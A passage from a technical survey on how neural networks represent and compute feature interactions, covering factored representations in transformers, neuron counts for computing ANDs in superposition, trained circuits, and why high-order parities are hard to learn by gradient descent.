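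Jeong and colleagues computed suitable 16-dimensional subspaces from the multiplication table before training. When they confined the input vectors to one of these, the median number of steps fell from 64,050 to 150. Networks confined to a random subspace never fitted even the training pairs. However, the input vectors don't have to match the subspace closely when a network trains freely. Eight of the 20 unconfined networks generalized fully with only 33% to 58% of their input vectors' squared length in the subspace.

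These results depend on the task having an exact rule. No rule about first and last names implies that Michael Jordan played basketball, so a network has to store something specific to that pair.

### Separate subspaces in transformers

Text doesn't come with its parts marked, so a network that stores parts has to discover them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers do this. They ran five random processes side by side and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 possible tokens. The token labels didn't show that each token had five components. The transformers learned to predict the next token.

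An ideal predictor needs ten numbers, two for each of the five processes, to summarize what past tokens reveal about the processes' hidden states. It could instead keep a joint summary with a number for every combination of the five hidden states. This summary is a tensor product of five vectors with three coordinates each, and because its entries have a fixed sum, it varies in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, the ten numbers determine the entire joint summary.

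After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint summary would have needed 135. The five processes occupied approximately perpendicular subspaces. The main experiments used a width of 120, too small for the full joint summary, but Shai and colleagues found the same pattern at a width of 480.

The task favours separate storage. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A language model's output layer turns sums into products by exponentiating, so the earlier layers don't have to compute any interaction between processes.

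A harder version of the task replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated and the ten numbers no longer determine the best prediction. At every noise level, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. The activations stayed close to ten dimensions with 20% noise, but later expanded with more noise. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards storing parts separately, even when this makes predictions worse.

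Processes can also influence one another. In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), up to five simulated agents passed messages around a ring, and a transformer learned to predict all the messages. Storing beliefs about each agent separately takes 8 dimensions per agent, while a joint summary for n agents takes 9^n − 1. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% or 95% of the variance was within one of the number predicted for separate storage. With five agents, a joint summary would have needed 124 dimensions to explain 95%.

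In a two-agent system, Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network used its separate beliefs about the agents to make predictions. The same method did not steer some of the other systems they tried effectively.

Separate storage depends on what the network observes. In another two-agent system, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs from the network. The ideal summary then grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the beliefs about the two agents were no longer separate. The trained networks' activations also spread from 16 dimensions on average to 27.

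Both groups trained small transformers on artificial data with known parts, and language may not divide into parts so neatly. The remaining 5% in their measure could also include many interactions as weak as those in the random layer of the previous section.

### Features with more than one dimension

The belief about one process in these experiments is a point in a two-dimensional region, and neither coordinate is a yes-or-no property. Shai and colleagues point out that overlaps between vectors in such a region are useful, unlike interference in superposition, because similar vectors stand for similar predictions.

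Networks that add whole numbers modulo 113 show how this affects counting. Chughtai and colleagues describe how earlier work by Nanda and colleagues found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle. In the simplest case, the number a has the angle θ = 2πa/113 and the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using the identities

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ and sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

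Four products therefore handle all 113² = 12,769 pairs. The networks use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A likely reason is that neighbouring points on a single circle are too close together to tell apart reliably.

Someone counting yes-or-no features could start with the 113 properties "the number is 0", "the number is 1" and so on. Each is threshold-readable from the circle because a line can separate any single point from the rest. A line can also separate any run of neighbouring points, which brings the total to 113 × 112 = 12,656 threshold-readable properties in two dimensions. Counting coordinates instead would give two features, and counting properties that the network handles as a whole would give one.

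The matrices for permutations have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Each matrix has 16 entries, but the algorithm needs all of them together. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the input vectors to half of the 16-dimensional subspace, the networks never generalized.

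## How many neurons it takes to compute interactions

Some layer must compute the interactions between features, whether a network stores combinations or only their parts. Stored combinations have to be computed first, and separate parts have to be combined whenever a later layer needs the result. A network can compute a great many interactions in advance if this takes about as many neurons as storing them, but there is reason to compute few if it takes far more.

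No weighted sum of two features a and b equals a AND b, so computing it takes a nonlinear step. Once a layer has computed the value, storing it takes only a direction, and later layers can copy it with weighted sums. The obvious way to compute the ANDs is to give every pair of features its own neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for a thousand features and about 5 × 10^11 for a million. Storing the ANDs of a thousand features takes only about 7,800 dimensions when ten features are true, by the earlier formula for overlapping directions.

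### Sharing neurons among pairs

Hänni and colleagues showed that the same neurons can compute the ANDs of many pairs of features if few features are true at once. In their construction, each neuron reads a set of features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of true features in its set minus one, or zero if none is true. We read off the AND of two features by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

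For example, eight features can sit at the corners of a cube, with 14 neurons that each read four corners. Six neurons read the faces, six read the rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, and two read the tetrahedra formed by alternate corners. Any two corners share exactly three neurons, and any three corners share exactly one. The table shows the reading for a AND b, where c, e and g are any other features.

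| True features | Total output of the three neurons | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 4/3 |
| a, c | 1 | 1/3 |
| a, c, e | 2 | 2/3 |
| c, e | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1/3 |
| a, c, e, g | 3 | 1 |

When at most three features are true, a cut-off at 5/6 classifies all 28 pairwise ANDs correctly, using half as many neurons as pairs. It fails with four true features because a false AND can then have a value of 1. Even when the cut-off works, a false AND can have a value of 2/3 instead of 0, which would matter to a later layer that used the value itself.

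For large N, Hänni and colleagues choose the sets at random. Every neuron reads each feature with probability p, so about p²d of the d neurons read both a and b. There are three cases:

1. If a and b are both true, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so the average is never too low.
2. If only a is true, each neuron outputs the number of other true features that it happens to read. The average is about p(s − 1).
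3. If neither is true, a neuron must read at least two other true features before it outputs anything, so the average is lower still.

All the errors are upward, and a smaller p reduces them, but p²d must stay large enough for the average to be reliable for every pair. Both conditions can hold if p is somewhat above 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²N/√d and prove that, for a fixed s, a width of order log⁸N/ε² makes every pairwise AND value-readable to within ε. This width is polylogarithmic in N, meaning it grows only as a power of log N.

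At N = 10^6, however, (log₂ N)^8 is about 2.5 × 10^10, before multiplying by 1/ε² and an unstated constant. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but even natural logarithms give 1.3 × 10^9. The theorem implies that the width eventually grows slowly, but we can conclude very little from it about networks of realistic size.

The construction needs far fewer neurons than this bound suggests. With base-2 logarithms, the proof's choice of p gives each pair about 158,000 shared neurons, but about a hundred are enough for a cut-off. If the cut-off is just below 1 and we require no mistakes on 99% of inputs, a pair with one true feature is misread only if its neurons read, on average, at least one other true feature each. The second row of the table comes from a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random numbers is far from its average. The third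 row uses the earlier formula for storing the basic features and their pairwise ANDs at the same reliability.

| | N = 1,000, s = 10 | N = 1,000,000, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one per pair | 499,500 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Neurons, random sets | 24,000 | 170,000 |
| Dimensions to store the ANDs | 7,800 | 53,000 |

Computing all pairwise ANDs takes about three times the width needed to store them, and both widths grow roughly as s² ln N. Stricter requirements require more neurons. Keeping false ANDs below 3/4 instead of just below 1 increases the 24,000 neurons to about 55,000. Requiring correct results on every input with at most 20 true features, instead of on 99% of inputs, increases the 170,000 to about two million.

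Hänni and colleagues extend the method to ANDs of r features by changing the bias to 1 − r. The sets then have to be larger so that enough neurons read all r features. For the three-way ANDs of 1,000 features with ten true, the same calculation gives about 310,000 neurons, which is 13 times as many as for pairs, although there are 333 times as many triples.

### Inputs in superposition

So far each basic feature has had its own coordinate. If the features are in superposition, each neuron in this construction must read its set of features from overlapping directions. It sums about pN readings, most of them from false features, which contribute only interference. If each reading is off by about 1/√d, the total error is typically about √(pN/d). With p near 1/√d, this is small only when d is well above N^(2/3).

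The paper's abstract gives this exponent. The theorem in the body gives a smaller width, about √N/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which Hänni and colleagues attribute to tracking the errors more carefully. For a million features, the two widths are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons before the logarithmic factors, which the paper doesn't specify.

Neither figure is a lower limit for computing all pairs. The neurons with random Gaussian weights described earlier apply their weights directly to the activation vector instead of reading individual features, and false features contribute nothing to that vector. This is why the theorem about these neurons allows N to be any fixed power of d, even when the inputs are in superposition.

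### Correcting errors between layers

In a deep network, errors can also grow from one layer to the next. If a and b are each off by at most ε, then ReLU(a + b − 1) can be off by 2ε. An error of 0.01 could double at every layer and exceed 1/2 after six layers.

With one feature per coordinate, two neurons per feature can remove these errors. The function

3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

is 0 for every x below 1/3 and 1 for every x above 2/3. But a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features and cannot afford to round each feature separately. Hänni and colleagues round the coordinates instead:

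1. Every feature gets a new code, which is +1 or −1 on a random set of about √(d/s) coordinates and 0 on the rest.
2. The layer reads the old features and adds up the codes of those that are true. Errors in the readings add noise to each coordinate.
3. It rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using eight ReLUs per coordinate. Noise below 1/3 disappears completely.

Rounding fails where too many true features share a coordinate. With a width of 5,120 and ten true features, each code uses about 23 coordinates, and three or more true features share a coordinate on only about one input in 20. Some interference remains because the new codes still overlap, but the layer resets the error to about the level that random directions produce, however many layers came before.

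A network that alternates these layers with AND layers can imitate a circuit of logic gates with N gates per level. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of N, and the network needs two layers for each level of the circuit. If at most s values are true at each level, the network needs a width of N^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors. It may fail on a negligible share of inputs.

This result is also useful only for very large networks. Even ignoring the logarithms, N^(2/3)s² is smaller than N only if N exceeds s⁶, which is a million for s = 10 and 64 million for s = 20. For smaller N, the circuit could use one neuron per gate.

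Hänni and colleagues describe weak evidence of error correction in a real model. They cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. Rounding would have this effect, but a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Computing a chosen list of ANDs

A useful network would compute particular interactions and pass them on, rather than make every pair readable. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how large a network must be to compute any given list of M′ pairwise ANDs, with parameters chosen for that list.

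Their lower bound comes from counting. N features have C(N,2) pairwise ANDs, and the number of ordered lists of M′ different ones is

C(N,2) × (C(N,2) − 1) × … × (C(N,2) − M′ + 1).

Every list needs its own setting of the parameters, so the number of parameter bits must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists, as in the earlier count of a network's possible settings. This logarithm is always at least of order M′ log M′. For 1,000 ANDs of 1,000 features, the minimum is about 18,900 bits.

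The width needed to store a given number of bits depends on the architecture. If a network has a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of bits it can store is proportional to d², so its width must be at least of order √(M′ log M′). For example, a million chosen ANDs of a million features take about 39 million bits to specify, so a single matrix of 16-bit weights needs a width of at least 1,560 to store them. At LLaMA-2-13B's width of 5,120, such a matrix could specify at most about 11 million ANDs, and probably far fewer, since a trained network is unlikely to use every bit of every weight.

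The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it covers any activation function. It also holds if the network may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of inputs. If one setting of the parameters worked for two lists, each list would disagree with the network on at most ε of the inputs, so the lists would disagree with each other on at most 2ε. We can therefore count only lists that all differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs.

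If the network is allowed some errors, the bound applies only when the inputs distinguish the lists of ANDs well enough. For example, if every pair of 1,000 features were an equally common input, a network that always answered "false" would get every AND right on 99.8% of inputs, for any list of 1,000 ANDs.

Adler and Shavit require the network to deliver each AND at a specified output, so part of the bound comes from the order of the list. If only the set of ANDs matters, the bound for error-free networks falls to order M′ log(C(N,2)/M′) bits, for lists of up to half of all pairs. In the example with 1,000 features, this reduces 18,900 bits to the 10,400 given earlier for specifying an unordered set.

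### Why the two results are compatible

The lower bound does not rule out the all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues, which needs only a polylogarithmic width. Computing all pairs is the fixed task described earlier. It involves only one list, so the counting bound is zero bits. If M′ is the number of all pairs, √(M′ log M′) is larger than N, but that bound does not apply to a fixed task.

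The all-pairs construction has a separate readout for each pair. The missing information is in the weights of these readouts, which the theorem doesn't count. If the next layer has to receive 1,000 particular ANDs, its weights must specify which ones. Adler and Shavit require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, so this selection has to fit into d × d matrices. They note that an earlier algorithm by three of the same researchers uses fewer neurons than their lower bound. Its inputs and outputs have separate coordinates, so its weight matrices are much larger than d × d.

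Adler and Shavit also prove a bound of the same order for a task without interactions, in which the network rearranges N features according to an arbitrary permutation. There are N! permutations, and specifying one takes about N log N bits. Their paper describes an exponential gap between the width needed to represent features, which can be of order log M′, and the width needed to compute them, which is about √M′. The permutation result suggests that much of this gap comes from connecting particular inputs to particular outputs, and that computing the ANDs themselves adds little.

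### A construction that nearly meets the bound

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network of width √M′ log M′ that computes any given list of M′ pairwise ANDs without error, in a constant number of layers, when at most two features are true. This width is within a factor of √(log M′) of the lower bound.

In the simplest version, every AND gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel:

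1. The network estimates the basic features from their overlapping codes.
2. For each AND on the list, it sends both features to the neurons of that AND's channel. With a bias of −1, these neurons output 1 if both features are true and 0 otherwise, apart from interference from other channels.
3. It averages over each channel, which weakens the interference, and writes the result in a new overlapping code.
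4. Further ReLUs round the remaining errors away.

The intermediate estimates have one number per feature or per AND, but they never appear as activations. Each is a weighted sum that feeds directly into another weighted sum, so the matrices for the two sums can be multiplied in advance into a single d × d matrix.

The all-pairs construction instead assigns each feature a set of neurons that stays the same in every pair. This is efficient for a feature that appears in many ANDs, but if a feature appears in only a few, most of its set's overlaps with other features' sets are unused. Adler and Shavit therefore divide the features into light ones, which appear in at most M′^(1/4) ANDs (about 32 for a million ANDs), and heavy ones, which appear in more. They use output channels for pairs of light features, feature-based channels for pairs of heavy ones, and a more complicated method for mixed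 pairs. Later work also found output channels in small trained networks.

The construction's main weakness is how quickly the width grows with s. Allowing s true features multiplies the width by a factor of order s × 2^s × log N. Ignoring the logarithm, this factor is about 10,000 for s = 10 and 21 million for s = 20. The construction nearly settles how the width depends on the number of ANDs, but it leaves open how wide a network must be when dozens of features are true.

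Some limit on s is probably unavoidable for a single layer. Adler and Shavit report that a layer able to compute arbitrary lists of pairwise ANDs on all inputs with fewer than about M′/log M′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture, widely used as an assumption in computer science, is that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large collection of binary vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

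### Reading ANDs directly from their parts

These results omit constants, logarithms or a strong dependence on s. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) derives sharp constants for a simpler setting. An activation vector of width d stores N basic features in random directions, and s of these features are true. All the neurons read this vector, and each AND still has its own neuron, which adds the readings of the AND's features and applies a cut-off.

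For a pairwise AND, the score without interference is 2 if both features are true, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. As before, interference adds an error with standard deviation σ = √(s/d) to each feature's reading. The largest error is about λ₁ = √(2 ln s) standard deviations among the s true features and about λ₀ = √(2 ln(N − s)) among the N − s false ones.

The highest score for a pair with one true feature combines the largest errors of both kinds and is about 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)σ. The lowest score for a pair with two true features is about 2 − 2λ₁σ. A cut-off fits between them if (3λ₁ + λ₀)σ is below 1, which gives

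d > s(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

If the cut-off must be 1.5, halfway between the clean scores, the condition is (λ₁ + λ₀)σ < 1/2, which gives a larger width. As with stored features, the best cut-off is above the halfway point because false features far outnumber true ones.

Both conditions require every AND to be correct on a typical input. Li and colleagues also consider the stricter criterion that the average number of wrong ANDs per input is close to zero. The table lists their four formulas and the widths for a million features, of which 20 are true.

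| | Cut-off at 1.5 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Every AND correct on a typical input | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 4,750 | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 3,180 |
| Average number of errors close to zero | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) ≈ 5,380 | 2s(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² ≈ 3,430 |

The criteria differ because errors come in groups. If one true feature has an unusually high reading, every pair that contains it gets a higher score, and many ANDs can fail at once. Inputs that cause this may be too rare to affect typical performance but still dominate the average. In an extreme simulation with 1,024 true features and about 10^193 features in total, all 4,096 sampled inputs had no errors, although the exact average was about 2.8 × 10^19 errors per input.

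An average over outputs can hide failures just as badly, so high average accuracy over all pairs is almost no evidence that a layer computes ANDs reliably. In another case with 1,024 true features, the layer made at least one mistake on 85% of inputs, but the expected share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10^−22, because almost all pairs contain no true feature and are very easy to classify. Li and colleagues prove that this share tends to zero whenever d/s grows without limit, whatever the value of N.

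The formulas are first-order approximations for large s, and each marks the middle of a transition between failure and success. We can check the case above with the exact formula for a single pair. With the best cut-off, there are about 0.4 errors per input on average at a width of 3,180. The average falls to about 0.01 at a width of 4,500, so at least 99% of inputs are free of errors. These figures assume that the true features are a random set. If someone can choose the set after seeing the directions, the width needed with a cut-off at 1.5 rises to order s² log N when N is much larger than s. This is close to Garg and colleagues' worst-case bound for reading stored features.

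### Larger groups and results passed onward

For ANDs of r features with the best cut-off, the width at which every AND is correct on a typical input is

s[(2r − 1)λ₁ + λ₀]².

The cut-off has to separate the r lowest readings of true features from the r − 1 highest ones plus the highest reading of a false feature, so there are 2r − 1 errors of size λ₁ and one of size λ₀. For a million features with 20 true, the formula gives about 1,190 neurons for the basic features alone, 3,180 for pairs, 6,100 for triples and 14,900 for groups of five. The figures for larger groups are probably too high, because the formula treats the r lowest of the 20 readings as all being as extreme as the lowest.

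The number of ANDs grows far faster than the width. A million features can form about 8 × 10^27 groups of five, but moving from pairs to groups of five increases the width by less than a factor of five. If N is much larger than any fixed power of s, λ₀ dominates and the order of the AND hardly affects the width. In that case, a near miss contains just one false feature, whatever the size of the group.

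This result favours storing basic features rather than their combinations. A vector of about 3,200 dimensions can hold a million basic features from which a single unit can compute any pairwise AND on most inputs. If the network wrote all the pairwise ANDs back into the vector, 210 stored features would be active instead of 20. If we treat those 210 as a random set, the first-order formula for reading stored features gives a width of about 24,000. Li and colleagues point out that later layers face this problem, because each must read a vector that contains the active outputs of earlier layers. A network that computes only the ANDs needed for the next step saves width and needs only one neuron for each of those ANDs.

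Other information in the vector also increases the required width. If the basic features account for only a quarter of the active directions, and the rest are independent and random, interference has four times the variance, so the required width is four times as large, or about 12,700 for the pairwise ANDs.

### From random directions to real networks

To learn whether a real network has enough neurons to compute its interactions, we would need bounds for finite sizes that account for how its features occur together. Li and colleagues list correlated and learned directions among the unsolved cases. They also have no sharp result for circuits with several layers, where errors in one layer affect many units in the next.

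Correlations between features could raise or lower the number of neurons needed. Many features never occur together, so a network doesn't have to distinguish all C(N,s) sets of true features. But related features may have similar directions, which makes near misses harder to reject. Suppose the direction for "about rugby" overlaps with the one for "about football" by 0.3. A positive text about rugby then scores 1.3 on "positive AND about football" before any other interference. With a cut-off at 1.6, the margin shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, so the network needs four times the width to reject that text as reliably. A network could use a readout that ignores the rugby direction, but it would have to do the same for every related feature.

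If researchers knew the directions of a model's features and which features are true of a given text, they could easily test all the pairs. Li and colleagues show that a layer that adds two readings and applies a common cut-off gets every pairwise AND right if it passes three checks. The two lowest readings of true features must add up to more than the cut-off. The highest reading of a true feature plus the highest reading of a false one must not exceed the cut-off, and the sum of the two highest readings of false features must not exceed it either. These three checks replace 5 × 10^11 tests and work for any set of directions, including learned ones. Li and colleagues propose trying the checks first on small trained networks, whose features researchers already know.

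## Which interactions training finds

The constructions in the previous section use weights chosen by hand. Real networks learn their weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss on a batch of examples. Gradient descent may never reach weights that compute many interactions with few neurons, even if such weights exist. Researchers have trained small networks on tasks with known answers to see which circuits appear, and theorists have worked out how much information the gradient contains about an interaction of a given order.

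### Dense circuits for pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task that Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. The main experiments used 100 basic features, exactly three of them true on each input, and a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. A trained linear readout had to output the value of all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. On each input, three pairs contain two true features, 291 contain one and 4,656 contain none. Only the first three ANDs are true, so a network that always answered "false" would have a low average error. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three kinds of pair counted equally.

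After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, assigned to the features in no visible pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, depending on the signs of their weights for a and b. The table shows the output of a neuron in each class if its bias is 0.05 and no other feature is true.

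| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We get the reading by adding the first and last classes, subtracting the two mixed ones and multiplying by 4. Other true features add noise to each neuron. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over all the neurons in a class.

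In the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads only a small share of the features. In the trained networks, every neuron reads every feature and contributes to every AND, even when there are enough neurons to give each AND its own. A dense neuron is noisier, but the readout averages many more of them. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d log²N) for the sparse one. By these estimates, the dense circuit's error has lower variance when s is below √d/log²N.

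That estimate ignores constants and doesn't explain the result at the sizes Newgas trained. For N = 100 and d = 1,000, √d/log²N is only about 1.5 with natural logarithms, and three features were true. Under the theorem's formula, each neuron would also read 67% of the features, which is not sparse. Newgas's other explanation, weight decay, is more convincing here. Training included this penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small ones. Much larger networks might still learn sparse circuits.

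Training refined interactions that were already readable from a random layer. By the earlier formula, 1,000 neurons with random Gaussian weights give each AND with an error of about 0.17 when three features are true. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

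XORs are readable from the trained layer too. With the weights in the table, the readout vector for a XOR b is about 3.5 times as long as the one for a. If both fit the data equally well, a probe with a penalty on large weights would favour a. Newgas suggests this is why probes for a basic feature can still generalize when XORs are readable.

Training often produced no useful interactions when there were ten or more true features, especially if there were no more neurons than features. Some networks output about 0.4(a + b) for every pair, which is the best multiple of a + b when the three cases are weighted equally. In others, the first layer barely changed and the network relied on the readout.

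### Separate codes for chosen ANDs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on Boolean formulas such as an OR of several ANDs. This task was more selective, because only the ANDs in the formula mattered. The trained networks used output channels like those Adler and Shavit had designed by hand. For each AND, both features had positive weights on the same few neurons, which served as the AND's code.

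Adler and colleagues found these codes by looking only at whether each weight was positive, negative or near zero, without running the network. For some kinds of formula, they could reconstruct the whole computation this way. The sign patterns were much more common than chance would produce, and they emerged gradually during training. As formulas got longer, the networks could no longer fit enough codes with little overlap, and their accuracy fell. They did not seem to have another method.

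These results are compatible with the dense circuits that Newgas found. A neuron that serves only a few pairs has an advantage when a formula contains only particular pairs, but not when every pair matters equally. The two theoretical constructions differed in the same way. In both experiments, the task explicitly rewarded computing the ANDs, so neither shows that a network would compute ANDs that its task doesn't need.

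### A dispute about sharing neurons

Every construction that computes many ANDs with few neurons uses the same neurons for several ANDs. Several papers have studied whether gradient descent can find this kind of sharing in a simpler task, computing ReLU(x) separately for each of many inputs. ReLU(x) depends on only one input, so it is not an interaction, but the network still has to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

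Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of which were zero on any example. For each input x, the correct output was x + ReLU(x). Each input had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional vector, and a residual connection carried this vector past the neurons to supply the x in each output. The trained network had a lower squared error than a naive network that gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They left open whether it was computation in superposition, because they suspected it depended less on sparse inputs.

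Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. The random directions overlap slightly, so each output receives a little of the other inputs, and the neurons have to cancel this leakage. The task is therefore equivalent to training 50 neurons on the target

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. That loss is 0.0833 per feature, half of the 1/6 that an ignored ReLU costs. With random matrices in place of M, the gain grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

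Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing term only helped gradient descent find a good solution that also worked without it. They trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training on the clean target, and the loss immediately returned to the naive level. Weights they built from M alone beat the naive loss but did worse than the trained network, so they couldn't account for the whole gain.

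Sharing could barely have reduced the loss on the clean target. The outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, so they lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions, while the correct outputs vary in 100. The squared error is at least the average squared size of the correct outputs in the directions the network misses. If the inputs are independent and each is nonzero with probability p, this lower bound is 1 − 3p/8 times the naive loss, or 99.3% of it for p = 0.02. The naive network is therefore nearly optimal, and its appearance is weak evidence about whether gradient descent can find shared circuits.

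The same calculation suggests that mixing helps because adding Mx makes the correct outputs vary more in some directions than in others, so a network can use its 50 dimensions for the directions with the most variation. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' directions lay mostly in the subspace of the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, the matrix that gives the correct outputs when all inputs are positive.

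### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Each of the 100 inputs was nonzero with probability 0.02, and the target was exactly ReLU(x). The 50 neurons again learned only half of the functions with squared error, but they learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

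The trained networks shared neurons through a simple code. Each input had weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the others, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the choice of neurons identified an input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one input on another input's neurons. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the second input's output was then the largest. Because this test intervenes on the activations, it is better evidence than the weights alone that the network uses the code.

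They also rebuilt the network from its code and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the code, one for the others, and an overall scale for the readout. This version had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. A hand-designed code with five neurons per input and small, even overlaps did about as well, at 1.12 times. It therefore matters little which neurons are assigned to each input, as long as the codes overlap evenly. None of the designed codes beat the trained network, and part of the variation in its weights remains unexplained.

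When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the naive network's error is 0 if it has learned that input and 1 if it hasn't, so its average total error is 1/2 for any exponent. A shared code spreads smaller errors across the outputs, so its total error depends on the exponent. In the ideal case, where the other 99 outputs receive equal interference, the fourth-power error is lowest when the active input's output is 0.82 and each of the others is about 0.08 away from zero. The total squared error is then 0.71, worse than the naive network's 1/2, but the total fourth-power error is only about 0.006. The trained network's outputs were also too small, at 0.81 of the correct value.

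So gradient descent can find shared circuits, and whether it does depends on how heavily the loss penalizes a few large errors relative to many small ones. Newgas's extra weight on true ANDs had a similar role. Language models usually minimize cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct next token, and we can't tell from either result what happens under that loss.

Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, offers a hint from a different task. Gibson trained a one-layer ReLU network to identify which few tokens of a large vocabulary were in its input and to give them equal probability. The loss was the KL divergence, which here differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. This network also learned sparse binary codes. It appeared to compute which neurons belonged to the code of at least one active token, and then to give high probability to every token whose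 whole code was in that set. In rare cases, the set contained the whole code of an absent token, and the network treated that token just like one that was present. Gibson has only a partial explanation of the mechanism.

### Why high-order XORs are hard to learn

The tasks so far reward functions of one or two features. For XORs of more features, gradient descent faces a problem that no choice of architecture removes. Suppose the target is the parity of r features out of N, all inputs are equally likely, and the network isn't told which r features matter. There are C(N,r) candidates. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the average gradient is almost the same for all of them. For squared error, the argument is short:

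1. The gradient is the average of (output − target) × (the derivative of the output with respect to the weights). The target affects only the average of target × derivative, which measures the correlation between the two.
2. Different parities are uncorrelated. A function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average squared size.
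3. Let G² be the average squared length of the derivative, over all the weights. The part of the gradient that depends on the target then has an average squared length of at most G²/C(N,r).

The examples contain enough information to identify the features. Identifying three features out of 1,000 takes about 27 bits, and each example supplies up to one bit. If the examples are noise-free, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can find the features quickly. Gradient descent has trouble because a guess with two of the three features right is no better correlated with the answer than a guess with none right.

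Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10N ReLU neurons to compute the parity of a random subset of its N inputs. At about N = 30, accuracy was still at chance after a reasonable amount of training, although the network was wide enough to represent every parity of those inputs.

The theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that it therefore doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time, must fail. A specially designed algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. The theorem also compares many possible targets. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that such bounds show only that, for any given algorithm, some parity is hard, and don't explain why one fixed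 parity, such as the XOR of all the inputs, is hard in practice.

Ordinary networks do learn parities of small order. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network designs on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as N raised to a multiple of r, near the theoretical lower limit, but it grew faster on larger problems.

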